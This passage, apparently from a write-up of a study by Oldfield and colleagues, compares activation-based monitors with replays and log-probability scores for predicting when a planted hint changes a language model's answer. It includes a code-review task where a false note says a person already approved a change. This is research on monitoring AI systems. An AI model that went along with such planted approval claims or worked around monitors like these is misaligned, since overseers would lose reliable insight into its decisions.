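| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Log-probabilities of A and B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, with no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Before rounding, the original run beat the best replay by 0.004 to 0.014, though for Gemma-4-12B the 95% confidence interval for this difference included zero. The log-probabilities, which can be computed from the final-layer activation, also did surprisingly well.

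A second task tested agents that review proposed code changes. The researchers inserted a note telling the agent that a person had already approved the change, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected it without the note. They used only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything. The original run beat the best replay by about 0.01 in both models. In Gemma-4-12B, the log-probabilities scored 0.82 and the trained monitor scored 0.80, though this difference could be due to chance.

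The advantage was often larger in cases where rewording the story changed whether the hint made a difference. All the detectors did worse on these cases, and the AUROC of the log-probability score was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. The monitors trained on the original run had the highest average in every model. This suggests the original activations help most when a decision depends on the exact wording, but each model's test set had only 126 to 172 such cases.

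For convenience, Oldfield and colleagues obtained even the "original" activations by running the model again on exactly the same tokens, after checking in Qwen3-14B that live activations gave almost identical results. An operator with the weights and the exact conversation can therefore recover nearly everything that a live monitor would use. The main practical benefit of reading activations live is not having to run the model again.

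The study does not show that text alone is enough. All the monitors used the same model that produced the answer, and a text classifier built on a different model might do worse. The answers were also one token long, so the advantage could be larger or smaller for a long response.

In a last experiment, the monitor read only the run without the hint and had to predict whether a given hint would have changed the answer. Monitors trained on the original run again did better than those trained on replays. The activations therefore helped to predict behaviour that had not yet happened, but only in Qwen3-14B and only for a choice between two answers.
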